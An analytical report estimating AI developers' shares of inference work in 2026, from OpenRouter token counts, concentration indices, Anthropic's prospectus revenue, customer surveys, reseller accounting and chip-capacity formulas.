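The world total for November 2026 has to be extrapolated from the mid-year estimate of 311 to 1,257 trillion tokens a day. Google's API traffic grew by a factor of about 1.7 between May and October. If everyone else's grew as fast, the total would be roughly 520 to 2,100 trillion, and OpenRouter's 30 trillion a day in the week ended 22 November would be between 1.4% and 5.7% of it. A share of 2% is still possible, but 1% would require a world total of 3,000 trillion. OpenRouter's share of tokens sold through APIs must be higher than its share of all tokens, because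 the API market excludes chatbots and other products that developers run themselves.

Even if OpenRouter handles 5.7% of all tokens, the coverage formula gives only a very wide range for worldwide shares. If Chinese models had 66% of OpenRouter's tokens, their share of all tokens could be anywhere from 4% to 98%. A narrower range requires assuming that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else's.

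Aubakirova and colleagues describe OpenRouter as "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics". Demirer and colleagues explicitly reject treating it as representative of market shares. They describe its customers as mostly app developers, who tend to work at young companies. Programming made up nearly half of the tokens in their data, and roleplay about 15%.

Large customers have good reasons to bypass OpenRouter. At the standard fee, a company that spends $10 million a year on tokens would pay OpenRouter $550,000 in fees, which it could avoid by signing a contract with the developer. According to the unconfirmed report mentioned earlier, Meta's staff used about 2 trillion Claude tokens a day in April. One day of that use is twice what all OpenRouter customers sent to Claude Opus 5.5 in the last full week of November.

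OpenRouter's coverage also varies enormously between developers. Google's services ran about 1.8 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter in late August, equal to 4% to 7% of the traffic on Google's API at the time. But Seed, the host that carries the name of ByteDance's model team, ran only 3.8 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, or 0.002% of the 180 trillion that ByteDance has published. Multiplying OpenRouter's shares by a single factor cannot correct for these differences.

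A developer's share on OpenRouter can rise when its total work does not. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek began limiting free users of its own chatbot on 16 November to reserve scarce computing power for paying API customers. Moving chips from the chatbot to the API increases the developer's tokens on OpenRouter and reduces its chatbot tokens, which OpenRouter does not count.

### Du's concentration index

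Du reports a steady fall in the concentration of the market for running models:

| Period | HHI | Number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

In Du's figures, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95% to 81%.

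Du took prices from OpenRouter but not token counts. Du acknowledges having no volume data and estimated market shares from an unnamed proxy, so readers can't tell whether the HHI is based on tokens, revenue, users or something else. The HHI doesn't describe OpenRouter, where Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point during 2025.

It is believable that concentration has fallen, because OpenAI had few serious competitors in early 2023 and several developers now sell models of similar quality. The exact level is much less certain, because the HHI is very sensitive to the largest share. If OpenAI's share in early 2026 were 44% instead of 34%, and every other firm's share were proportionally smaller, the HHI would be about 2,610, which would cancel nearly all of the decline since the third quarter of 2024.

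Du concludes that the market has moved from "highly" to "moderately" concentrated and is correcting itself, which makes antitrust action less urgent. This conclusion depends on counting a market as highly concentrated only if its index is above 2,500. American antitrust agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, so a market with an index of 2,086 is still highly concentrated by their standard.

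Even analysts who have volumes get very different results depending on what they count. For OpenRouter in the second half of 2026, the HHI was about 1,090 (equivalent to about nine equal firms) for hosts' shares of estimated dollars in August and about 1,630 (about six firms) for developers' shares of requests in October. For developers' shares of tokens in the last week of November, it was at least 2,200 (at most about four and a half firms), mostly because of DeepSeek. An HHI calculated from an unnamed proxy could match any of these figures by accident.

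## Using revenue and customer spending to estimate shares

Revenue gives a share of running AI work in which each token counts for what somebody paid for it. If actor *i* sells $T_{ik}$ tokens of kind *k* at a price of $p_{ik}$, its revenue $R_i$ is the sum of price times quantity, and its share is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k p_{ik} T_{ik}}{\sum_j \sum_k p_{jk} T_{jk}} = \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}$$

Revenue share is the share formula from the start, with prices as the weights. An analyst doesn't need to know prices and token counts separately, because the formula only needs the two multiplied together, which is the revenue that companies have to report to their investors. Reported revenue is also more reliable than a token count announced at a product launch, because a company that misstates its revenue in a prospectus can face lawsuits, and nobody checks the token count.

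### Work that brings in little or no revenue

Margins, subsidies and price cuts all distort prices as a measure of work, and revenue also misses the large amount of AI work that is never sold. Many of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and most of Google's tokens go to its own products, such as Search, which makes its money from advertising. A developer's own staff don't buy tokens from it, and a bank that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines pays for chips and electricity but pays DeepSeek nothing. Revenue therefore understates the shares of Google, ByteDance, Meta and any developer that publishes its weights, and overstates the shares of companies that sell mainly to businesses.

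Even Anthropic runs some AI work for free. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude used up to $640 million of computing in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.38 billion for paying customers.

Usage-based revenue is a better guide to how much AI work a provider runs than subscription revenue, because someone who pays a flat $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they use a hundred thousand tokens or a hundred million. Most of Anthropic's revenue is usage-based. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), customers who paid by use brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025 and subscribers $789 million, or 17% of the total. Usage-based revenue includes more than API revenue, since a company can also pay by use for its staff to work in one of Anthropic's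 own applications. The two are becoming harder to separate. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, more than half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both the developer platform and an Anthropic application in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

Revenue can also grow faster than the work it pays for. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Tom's Hardware found that the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Paid work could have grown as fast as revenue only if each dollar spent on computing bought about six times as much work as a year earlier. Chips and software did improve, but Anthropic also says that demand has exceeded its supply of computing power, which tends to keep prices high. Some of the growth in its revenue share probably came from higher margins.

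Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include other AI developers that train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic runs the tokens they buy, so those tokens belong in its share, even when they help a rival improve its model.

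### Anthropic's published accounts

Anthropic has published far more financial information than its competitors because it is selling shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October and gives results up to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic filed the latest version, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November.

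| Period | Revenue | Scaled up to a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | Audited |
| 2024 | $386 million | – | Audited |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | – | Audited |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | Company-stated, unaudited |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | Company-stated, unaudited |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | Company-stated, unaudited |

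The first-quarter figure is first-half revenue of $16.29 billion minus second-quarter revenue. Unaudited quarterly figures are normal in a prospectus and are still much more reliable than a number from a press interview.

The third column is a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For a company growing this quickly, the run rate is much higher than the revenue it earned over the past year. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion, roughly half of its third-quarter run rate. Either figure can be used, but an analyst has to use the same one for every company, and for the same months. Against a rival with a run rate of $40 billion, Anthropic would have 54% of the two companies' combined revenue at its second-quarter rate and 63% at its third-quarter rate.

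The accounts also narrow the range for Anthropic's share of the world's tokens in mid-2026, which the token counts could only place between 0.2% and 49%. At $7.08 per million tokens, the price Vantage's estimates imply for Anthropic's customers on OpenRouter, the second-quarter run rate of $46.2 billion is equivalent to about 18 trillion tokens a day. At the 68 cents that Ramp found American businesses paying across all models, it is equivalent to 186 trillion. With these limits, the earlier calculation gives Anthropic between 2% and 38% of tokens. The true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of that range because Claude costs more than the average model, although subscribers and free users pay less per token than OpenRouter's customers do.

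### OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers

OpenAI's revenue is much less certain. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualized revenue. This figure comes from the company, is not backed by published accounts, and combines ChatGPT subscriptions with API sales. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale but postponed it until next year, so an audited figure could be many months away.

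Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report revenue from its Gemini models separately. It reports revenue for Google Cloud, but that figure also includes storage, ordinary computing and the chips that Anthropic rents. Using it alongside Anthropic's revenue would count some work twice, because a customer pays Anthropic for an answer and Anthropic pays Google for the hardware that produced it.

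Token counts can give a rough estimate instead. Google's API figures for May and October suggest it was handling about 37 trillion tokens a day midway through the third quarter. At Ramp's 68 cents per million, those tokens would bring in $9 billion a year. At the $1.45 that Vantage's estimates imply for Google's services on OpenRouter, they would bring in nearly $20 billion. Some API use is free, which would lower both figures, and neither includes Gemini subscriptions. Allowing up to $10 billion for subscriptions, which is only a guess, gives a range of $9 billion to $30 billion.

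The same method relies on weaker data for Chinese developers. China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025. Even at 69 cents per million tokens, the price Vantage's estimates imply for DeepSeek, revenue would be $1.3 billion for the whole year, less than a third of Anthropic's. At the 18 cents implied for Xiaomi, it would be $350 million.

By June 2026, CAICT counted between eight and nine times as many daily tokens in China as the official survey's average for 2025. If use on public clouds grew by the same factor, it reached about 46 trillion tokens a day, worth between $3 billion and $12 billion a year. This estimate excludes most foreign customers of Chinese models, but low prices limit how much they can add to it.

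### How resellers change the figures

Anthropic and OpenAI record some of their sales differently. When a cloud company sells Claude, accountants must decide whether Anthropic or the cloud company is the principal in the sale, and the other is the agent. The principal records the customer's full payment as revenue and the partner's cut as an expense (gross accounting), while the agent records only the part it keeps as revenue (net accounting). Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

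Anthropic regards itself as the principal. Reuters found that its filing reports the fees it pays to cloud partners as an operating expense, under "sales, marketing, and partnerships", so the customer's full payment stays in its revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. McKenna said that two companies with the same business model could reasonably come to different conclusions.

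Anthropic records the full payment even on Bedrock, where Amazon is the host, so being the principal does not require running the model.

The table below follows two $100 purchases. Amazon's fee is based on 2025, when Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through clouds and paid $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* uses an example in which OpenAI records about 20 cents of each dollar. The last row assumes that Amazon acts as an agent and Microsoft as a principal, which would be consistent with how the developers account for the sales.

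| | Claude through Amazon | OpenAI's model through Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer records as revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Developer has left after its partner's cut | $84 | $20 |
| Cloud company would record as revenue | $16 | $100 |

The customers have spent the same amount, but Anthropic has 83% of the two developers' recorded revenue and OpenAI has 17%. Adding up the revenue of all four companies would give $236 for $200 of purchases.

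Commentators usually correct for this by converting Anthropic's revenue to a net figure. Axios cites an unnamed person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that would lower it by 6% to 10%. Fees in the 2025 accounts were within that range, at 7.6% of revenue, but they seem to have risen a great deal since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that fees to channel partners, including the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase alone is about 17% of the half-year's revenue. It is also about 35% of what Anthropic sold through clouds, more than double the 2025 rate, so either the terms changed or a good part of the money went to other partners. Subtracting 17% would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter run rate from $67.8 billion to about $56 billion.

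For measuring running AI work, it makes more sense to count the customer's full payment for both companies than to use net figures, which are useful to investors who want to know how much money each company keeps. A $100 purchase from Microsoft pays for about as much work as a $100 purchase from Amazon, however the partners divide the money. Anthropic's revenue already includes the full payment. OpenAI's would have to be adjusted up by a lot, because in Futurum Group's example each dollar it records from a partner represents five dollars of customer spending. If $2 billion of OpenAI's $40 billion came from such sales, customers would have paid $10 billion for them, and its adjusted revenue would be $48 billion.

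Anthropic has 63% of the two companies' combined recorded run rates. The two corrections happen to lower this share by similar amounts. Deducting 17% from Anthropic's run rate lowers it to 58%, and adding $8 billion to OpenAI's lowers it to 59%. The difference in accounting therefore explains only a small part of Anthropic's lead, unless OpenAI makes far more of its sales through partners than this example assumes.

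Choosing whether to credit developers or hosts matters much more than choosing between gross and net accounting, because crediting hosts could move up to 48% of Anthropic's revenue to the cloud companies.

### Two surveys of business customers

Surveys ask buyers how they divide their spending, which avoids differences in accounting. Two venture capital firms published surveys covering late 2025, with different companies in the lead. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending and OpenAI 27%, while Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI's share at about 56%.

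Each firm's results favoured a company it had invested in. Menlo Ventures is a major investor in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and also in xAI. This doesn't show that either firm altered its results, but investors choose whom to ask and how to define the market, and they tend to know people who buy from the companies they back.

Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American decision-makers, and Andreessen Horowitz about 100 executives at very large companies. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 percentage points in OpenAI's share. If companies' individual shares for OpenAI typically varied by 35 points around the average, 100 companies with equal budgets would give a 95% margin of error of about 7 points:

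$$1.96 \times \frac{35}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 6.9$$

The margin widens if a few companies do most of the spending, because the result then depends mostly on their answers. If the 100 companies provided only as much information as 20 with equal spending, the margin would be about 15 points, still only half the gap.

The kind of company surveyed probably matters more. A very large corporation often has a long-standing contract with Microsoft and can add OpenAI's models to it without approving a new supplier. Anthropic did especially well with companies that write a lot of software, many of them younger and smaller. A survey of big corporations would therefore likely show more spending on OpenAI than a survey of businesses of all kinds.

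The surveys also differ in what they count as spending. Menlo Ventures' shares are for spending on model APIs, which excludes ChatGPT accounts for office staff. An executive asked more generally about spending on OpenAI might well include those accounts. Suppose OpenAI had 27% of API spending, as Menlo Ventures found, and 80% of spending on chatbot accounts, a figure invented for illustration. If chatbot accounts made up 55% of the total, OpenAI's share of the two together would be 56%, and both surveys could be right about their own markets.

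Anthropic's accounts allow a partial check. If its $3.8 billion of usage-based revenue in 2025 was 40% of the market, OpenAI's 27% share was worth about $2.6 billion. If OpenAI had 56% of the same market, Anthropic had at most 44%, and OpenAI's sales were at least $4.8 billion. OpenAI's prospectus might show which estimate is closer, if it separates API sales from subscriptions and gives the full value of sales through Microsoft.

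Menlo Ventures' definition is better for measuring running AI work, since API spending rises with use and the price of an office account usually doesn't. But both surveys are poor guides to late 2026, because Anthropic earned about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and more than eight times as much in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was roughly 900%, which means existing customers spent about nine times what they had a year earlier.

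### Card and invoice data

Payment records are more recent than the surveys and don't depend on memory. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, can see what its customers pay AI companies. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic received 60.1% of these customers' spending on AI tokens in the week ended 11 October 2026.

This supports Menlo Ventures' finding that Anthropic leads in sales by the token, and suggests that its lead has grown. But Ramp's customers are mostly American, and younger technology companies are probably overrepresented among them. A single week can also be unusual.

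Spending data can also miss sales through clouds. When a company buys Claude through Amazon, its card statement or invoice may show only a larger payment to AWS that includes the cost of Claude. If Ramp misses all such sales, the 60.1% covers only direct purchases. Anthropic made about 52% of its sales directly in the first half of 2026, so if all the spending Ramp recorded equals 100 units, Anthropic's total would be 60.1 / 0.52, or about 116 units. The effect on its share depends on how much the other developers sell through clouds.

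| Other developers' sales through clouds | Anthropic's corrected share |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 48%, the same as Anthropic | 60% |
| 70% | 47% |

Anthropic's share is much lower on OpenRouter, where its own services took only 18% of the estimated dollars in late August. But those dollars come to about $1.1 billion a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's run rate, and customers who want only Claude have little reason to use a platform whose main attraction is a choice of models. Anthropic's share of spending is probably closer to Ramp's 60.1% among American businesses and to OpenRouter's 18% among developers who compare many models.

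### Revenue shares in the third quarter of 2026

These estimates use annual rates for the third quarter. Anthropic's is $67.8 billion. OpenAI's is between the $40 billion it has claimed and $70 billion, a upper limit that allows for growth since the summer. Google's is $9 billion to $30 billion, and all Chinese developers together have $3 billion to $12 billion. The assumed range for other developers, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, is $0 to $10 billion. Each company's lowest share is calculated from its own low figure and everyone else's high figures, and its highest share from the reverse.

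Counting customers' full payments raises OpenAI's upper figure to $82 billion, assuming that up to $3 billion of its revenue is its one-fifth share of sales through partners. The last column uses Ramp's data for a week in October, with the correction for cloud sales. Since the Ramp figure covers only Anthropic, the column can show only how much was left for everyone else combined.

| Developer | Revenue as recorded | Customers' full payments | American businesses' token spending |
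|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36–57% | 34–57% | 47–74% |
| OpenAI | 25–47% | 25–51% | 0–53% |
| Google | 5–21% | 5–21% | 0–53% |
| All Chinese developers | 2–9% | 2–9% | 0–53% |
| All others | 0–8% | 0–8% | 0–53% |

Anthropic had more than half of recorded revenue only if OpenAI's annual revenue rate was below about $56 billion and all other providers were near the low end of their estimated ranges. OpenAI could even have been slightly ahead of Anthropic. The uncertainty about OpenAI's revenue affects the result far more than the difference between gross and net accounting.

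Anthropic and OpenAI together had at least about 70% of recorded revenue, even using the highest figure for every other developer. The HHI is between about 2,800 and 4,400, equivalent to two to four equal firms. ByteDance alone processed at least 14% of the world's tokens in mid-2026, while all Chinese developers together earned less than 10% of recorded revenue. Much of that difference comes from low prices and ByteDance's free apps, so it is weak evidence of how much useful work Chinese developers' models do.

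## Estimating inference capacity and separating it from training and internal use

The AI work that revenue misses still needs chips. An analyst who knows what hardware a provider has can therefore estimate how much work it could be running, whether or not anyone pays for it. The estimate is the number of chips, times the speed they actually reach, times the fraction of their time spent on inference, divided by the arithmetic per token:

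$$T = \frac{86{,}400 \times N \times C \times u \times f}{2A}$$

Here *T* is tokens per day, *N* is the number of chips and *C* is each chip's peak number of operations per second. Utilisation, *u*, is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful arithmetic. *f* is the fraction of chip time spent on inference, and *A* is the model's number of active parameters. A day has 86,400 seconds.

Suppose a provider has 1 million chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. They run at 10% utilisation and spend half of their time on inference, and the model has 50 billion active parameters. The provider can then process about 43 trillion tokens a day, slightly less than Google's API was handling in October 2026:

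$$\frac{86{,}400 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 0.1 \times 0.5}{2 \times 50 \times 10^{9}} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{13}$$

Most providers use several kinds of chip, so the count needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts each chip to Nvidia H100-equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit speeds. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision and about 10¹⁵ at 16-bit. The example uses the 16-bit speed, and its 10% utilisation is equivalent to about 5% of the 8-bit peak. Applying the 10% to the 8-bit speed would therefore double the result.

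The formula also leaves out cached tokens, which take very little arithmetic. If every customer ran coding agents with the token mix that Smékal measured, a provider that included cached tokens could report the same 43 trillion as nearly 700 trillion.

### Why chips run far below their peak

When a chip generates text, most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while it fetches the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. If each of the 50 billion active parameters takes one byte, the chip can read the full set 67 times a second, so it can generate at most 67 tokens a second for a single conversation. The arithmetic for those tokens uses less than 1% of the chip's peak speed.

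Hosts raise utilisation by serving many conversations in a batch. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to compute the next token of every conversation. In this example, a batch of about 150 would be enough to keep the chip fully used.

But the chip must also store and re-read the results of its earlier calculations for each conversation. If these take 100,000 bytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 10 billion bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory and the parameters fill 50 billion, so only three such conversations fit, and utilisation stays at about 1%. Hosts can fit more by spreading one copy of the model over many chips or by using newer chips with more memory, but long conversations still take up a lot of memory.

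Reading wastes much less capacity, so a provider's average utilisation depends on what its customers do. Suppose its chips reach 40% while reading and 2% while writing, and customers send *r* fresh input tokens for each output token:

$$u = \frac{r+1}{\dfrac{r}{0.40} + \dfrac{1}{0.02}}$$

The average is 7% with three input tokens per output token and 14% with nine. One provider could therefore process twice as many tokens per day as another with the same chips and model, because it mostly summarises documents while the other mostly writes long answers.

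These utilisation rates are illustrative. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce implied that the chips would reach about 24% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch AI does not model utilisation in its newer estimates of chip use.

Counting H100-equivalents has a similar weakness, because the conversion ignores memory. AI 2027 treats a chip's arithmetic speed as a strong proxy for its usefulness in inference. The proxy works for comparing fleets of similar chips, but it is getting worse because the world's capacity for running agents has been growing faster than its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic.

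### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their example values. The range for chips has the same relative width as Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic. The range for active parameters runs from DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion to the top of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The other two ranges are rough judgements.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Trillions of tokens per day |
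|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million | 0.7–1.4 million | 30–60 |
| Fraction of time on inference | 50% | 25–75% | 22–65 |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 300–37 billion | 7–58 |
| Utilisation | 10% | 3–30% | 13–130 |

Varying utilisation or active parameters across its range changes the token estimate about eight- to tenfold, while varying the number of chips changes it only twofold. Better data on chips would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range is roughly 3 trillion to 90 trillion tokens a day.

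Shares are easier to estimate than totals, because any error that affects every provider equally cancels out. When the share is one of arithmetic, active parameters drop out as well, and with *N* in H100-equivalents the formula becomes

$$s_i = \frac{N_i\,u_i\,f_i}{\sum_j N_j\,u_j\,f_j}$$

If utilisation is about the same everywhere, an analyst needs only each provider's chips and the fraction of them that run models.

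### The chips that five developers use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power available to five American developers at the end of 2025. Some of the chips may have been idle at times.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the world's working AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% |
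| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 4–5% |

The last column divides each central estimate by two possible world totals. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. On these totals, the five developers together had 38% to 51% of working chips. The 51% figure is a little too high, since slower installation would also reduce the chips available to Google and Meta, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure was probably under half.

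The estimate for OpenAI is well supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converted this to chips using the power consumption of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, which gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

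Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a number in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small. By power, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it also uses cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google.

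Data centre estimates give some support to the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic probably also uses a site in Mississippi with the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. It rents Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100 equivalents is plausible.

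For Google and Meta, the difficulty is estimating what share of the company's chips its AI lab uses. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation and has said that around half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Meta uses much of its hardware to choose advertisements and posts, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the AI lab's share runs from about a third to four fifths. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in Colossus 1 and 2, two data centres near Memphis that its parent company has described in detail.

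These chip counts are roughly consistent with Google's published token counts. With the example's other inputs, DeepMind's 1.58 million H100-equivalents could process about 68 trillion tokens a day. Google reported 107 trillion across all its products the following May, after several more months of growth. The match is weak evidence for any single input, because a model twice as large running at twice the utilisation would give the same total.

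### Owners and countries

The biggest owners of AI chips are mostly different companies from the biggest users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and most of the hardware belongs to cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google held about 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and three quarters of that came from chips it designed itself.

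SpaceX's Memphis data centres add about 3 percentage points to the 71%, so American companies owned at least 74% of AI computing power. Chinese companies together owned at most 26%, and probably far less, since that remainder also includes smaller American cloud companies and owners in the rest of the world. These bounds depend on Epoch AI's data, which cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei but leave out the small numbers that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. The data also record who owns the chips, not where they are, so machines that a Chinese company rents abroad from an American cloud company count as American.

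The bound helps to interpret CAICT's estimate that China was using 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. With the inputs from the example, that would take 11.6 million H100-equivalents, more than half of the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned at most 5.2 million at that point, and doubling that by June would still not have been enough. Either CAICT's total includes many cached tokens or most of the work runs on small models. With 10 billion active parameters instead of 50 billion, 2.3 million H100-equivalents would be enough.

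### What changed in 2026

Anthropic has added capacity quickly since the end of 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which holds the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier grew by the equivalent of another 200,000 H100s in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone would bring Anthropic to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly what OpenAI had six months earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple.

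SpaceX now rents AI chips to its competitors. By mid-2026 it owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents but had about 1.1 million left for its own models after renting out Colossus 1. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month.

Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December, according to Tom's Hardware. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI, a rival developer, will be able to take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity within about three months. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google are much harder to end.

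Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch's hypothetical example of how quickly that could change, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. They would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Quadrupling matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025, but nobody knows whether either company can get the money and chips to keep growing that fast.

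### How Anthropic divides its computing

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of how much of a developer's computing goes to serving its customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware broke down that spending using figures from the prospectus and its own estimate of free use.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
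|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The figure for paying customers is Anthropic's cost of revenue, an accounting line for what a company spends to deliver what it sells. It is an upper limit on computing for customers because the line can also include other expenses, such as customer support. Subtracting it and the highest estimate for free access from the total leaves the least that Anthropic can have spent on everything else:

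$$8.95 - 2.38 - 0.64 = 5.93, \qquad \frac{5.93}{8.95} = 66\%$$

If the true cost of serving customers and free users is lower, the remainder is larger. The percentages are shares of money, so they match shares of chip time only if a dollar buys about the same amount of computing for each purpose.

The accounts do not divide the 66% between training and internal use. They classify expenses by purpose, and a training run and an engineer's coding agent can both count as research and development. Anthropic says it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company assigns capacity where it is most productive. The same chip may serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, so there is no fixed group of training chips to report. Anthropic may also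 prefer not to tell competitors how much it spends on its next model.

Anthropic more than doubled its spending on serving paying customers in a year, but their share fell because spending on training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold. Anthropic expanded these other uses despite unmet customer demand. If it stopped them all, it could serve roughly three times as much outside work with the same chips, assuming the chips are equally good at both kinds of work.

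Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter, $9.9 billion, was larger than its bill for the entire first half, but its capacity grew by less than the bill. Rijo reports that $5 billion of the quarter's computing came from short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. If they cost twice as much per chip, for example, the $9.9 billion bought as much computing as $7.4 billion would have at long-term prices.

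### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company split its computing about equally between inference and R&D in 2025, and that R&D's share was higher in 2024. Most of the R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The size of a well-known training run is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a developer uses for work other than inference.

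The half of OpenAI's computing used for inference includes serving ChatGPT's free users, so it should be compared with Anthropic's computing for paying and free users combined. That share was at most 49% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2025 and at most 34% a year later. The two companies may have divided their computing similarly in 2025, before Anthropic moved further towards research.

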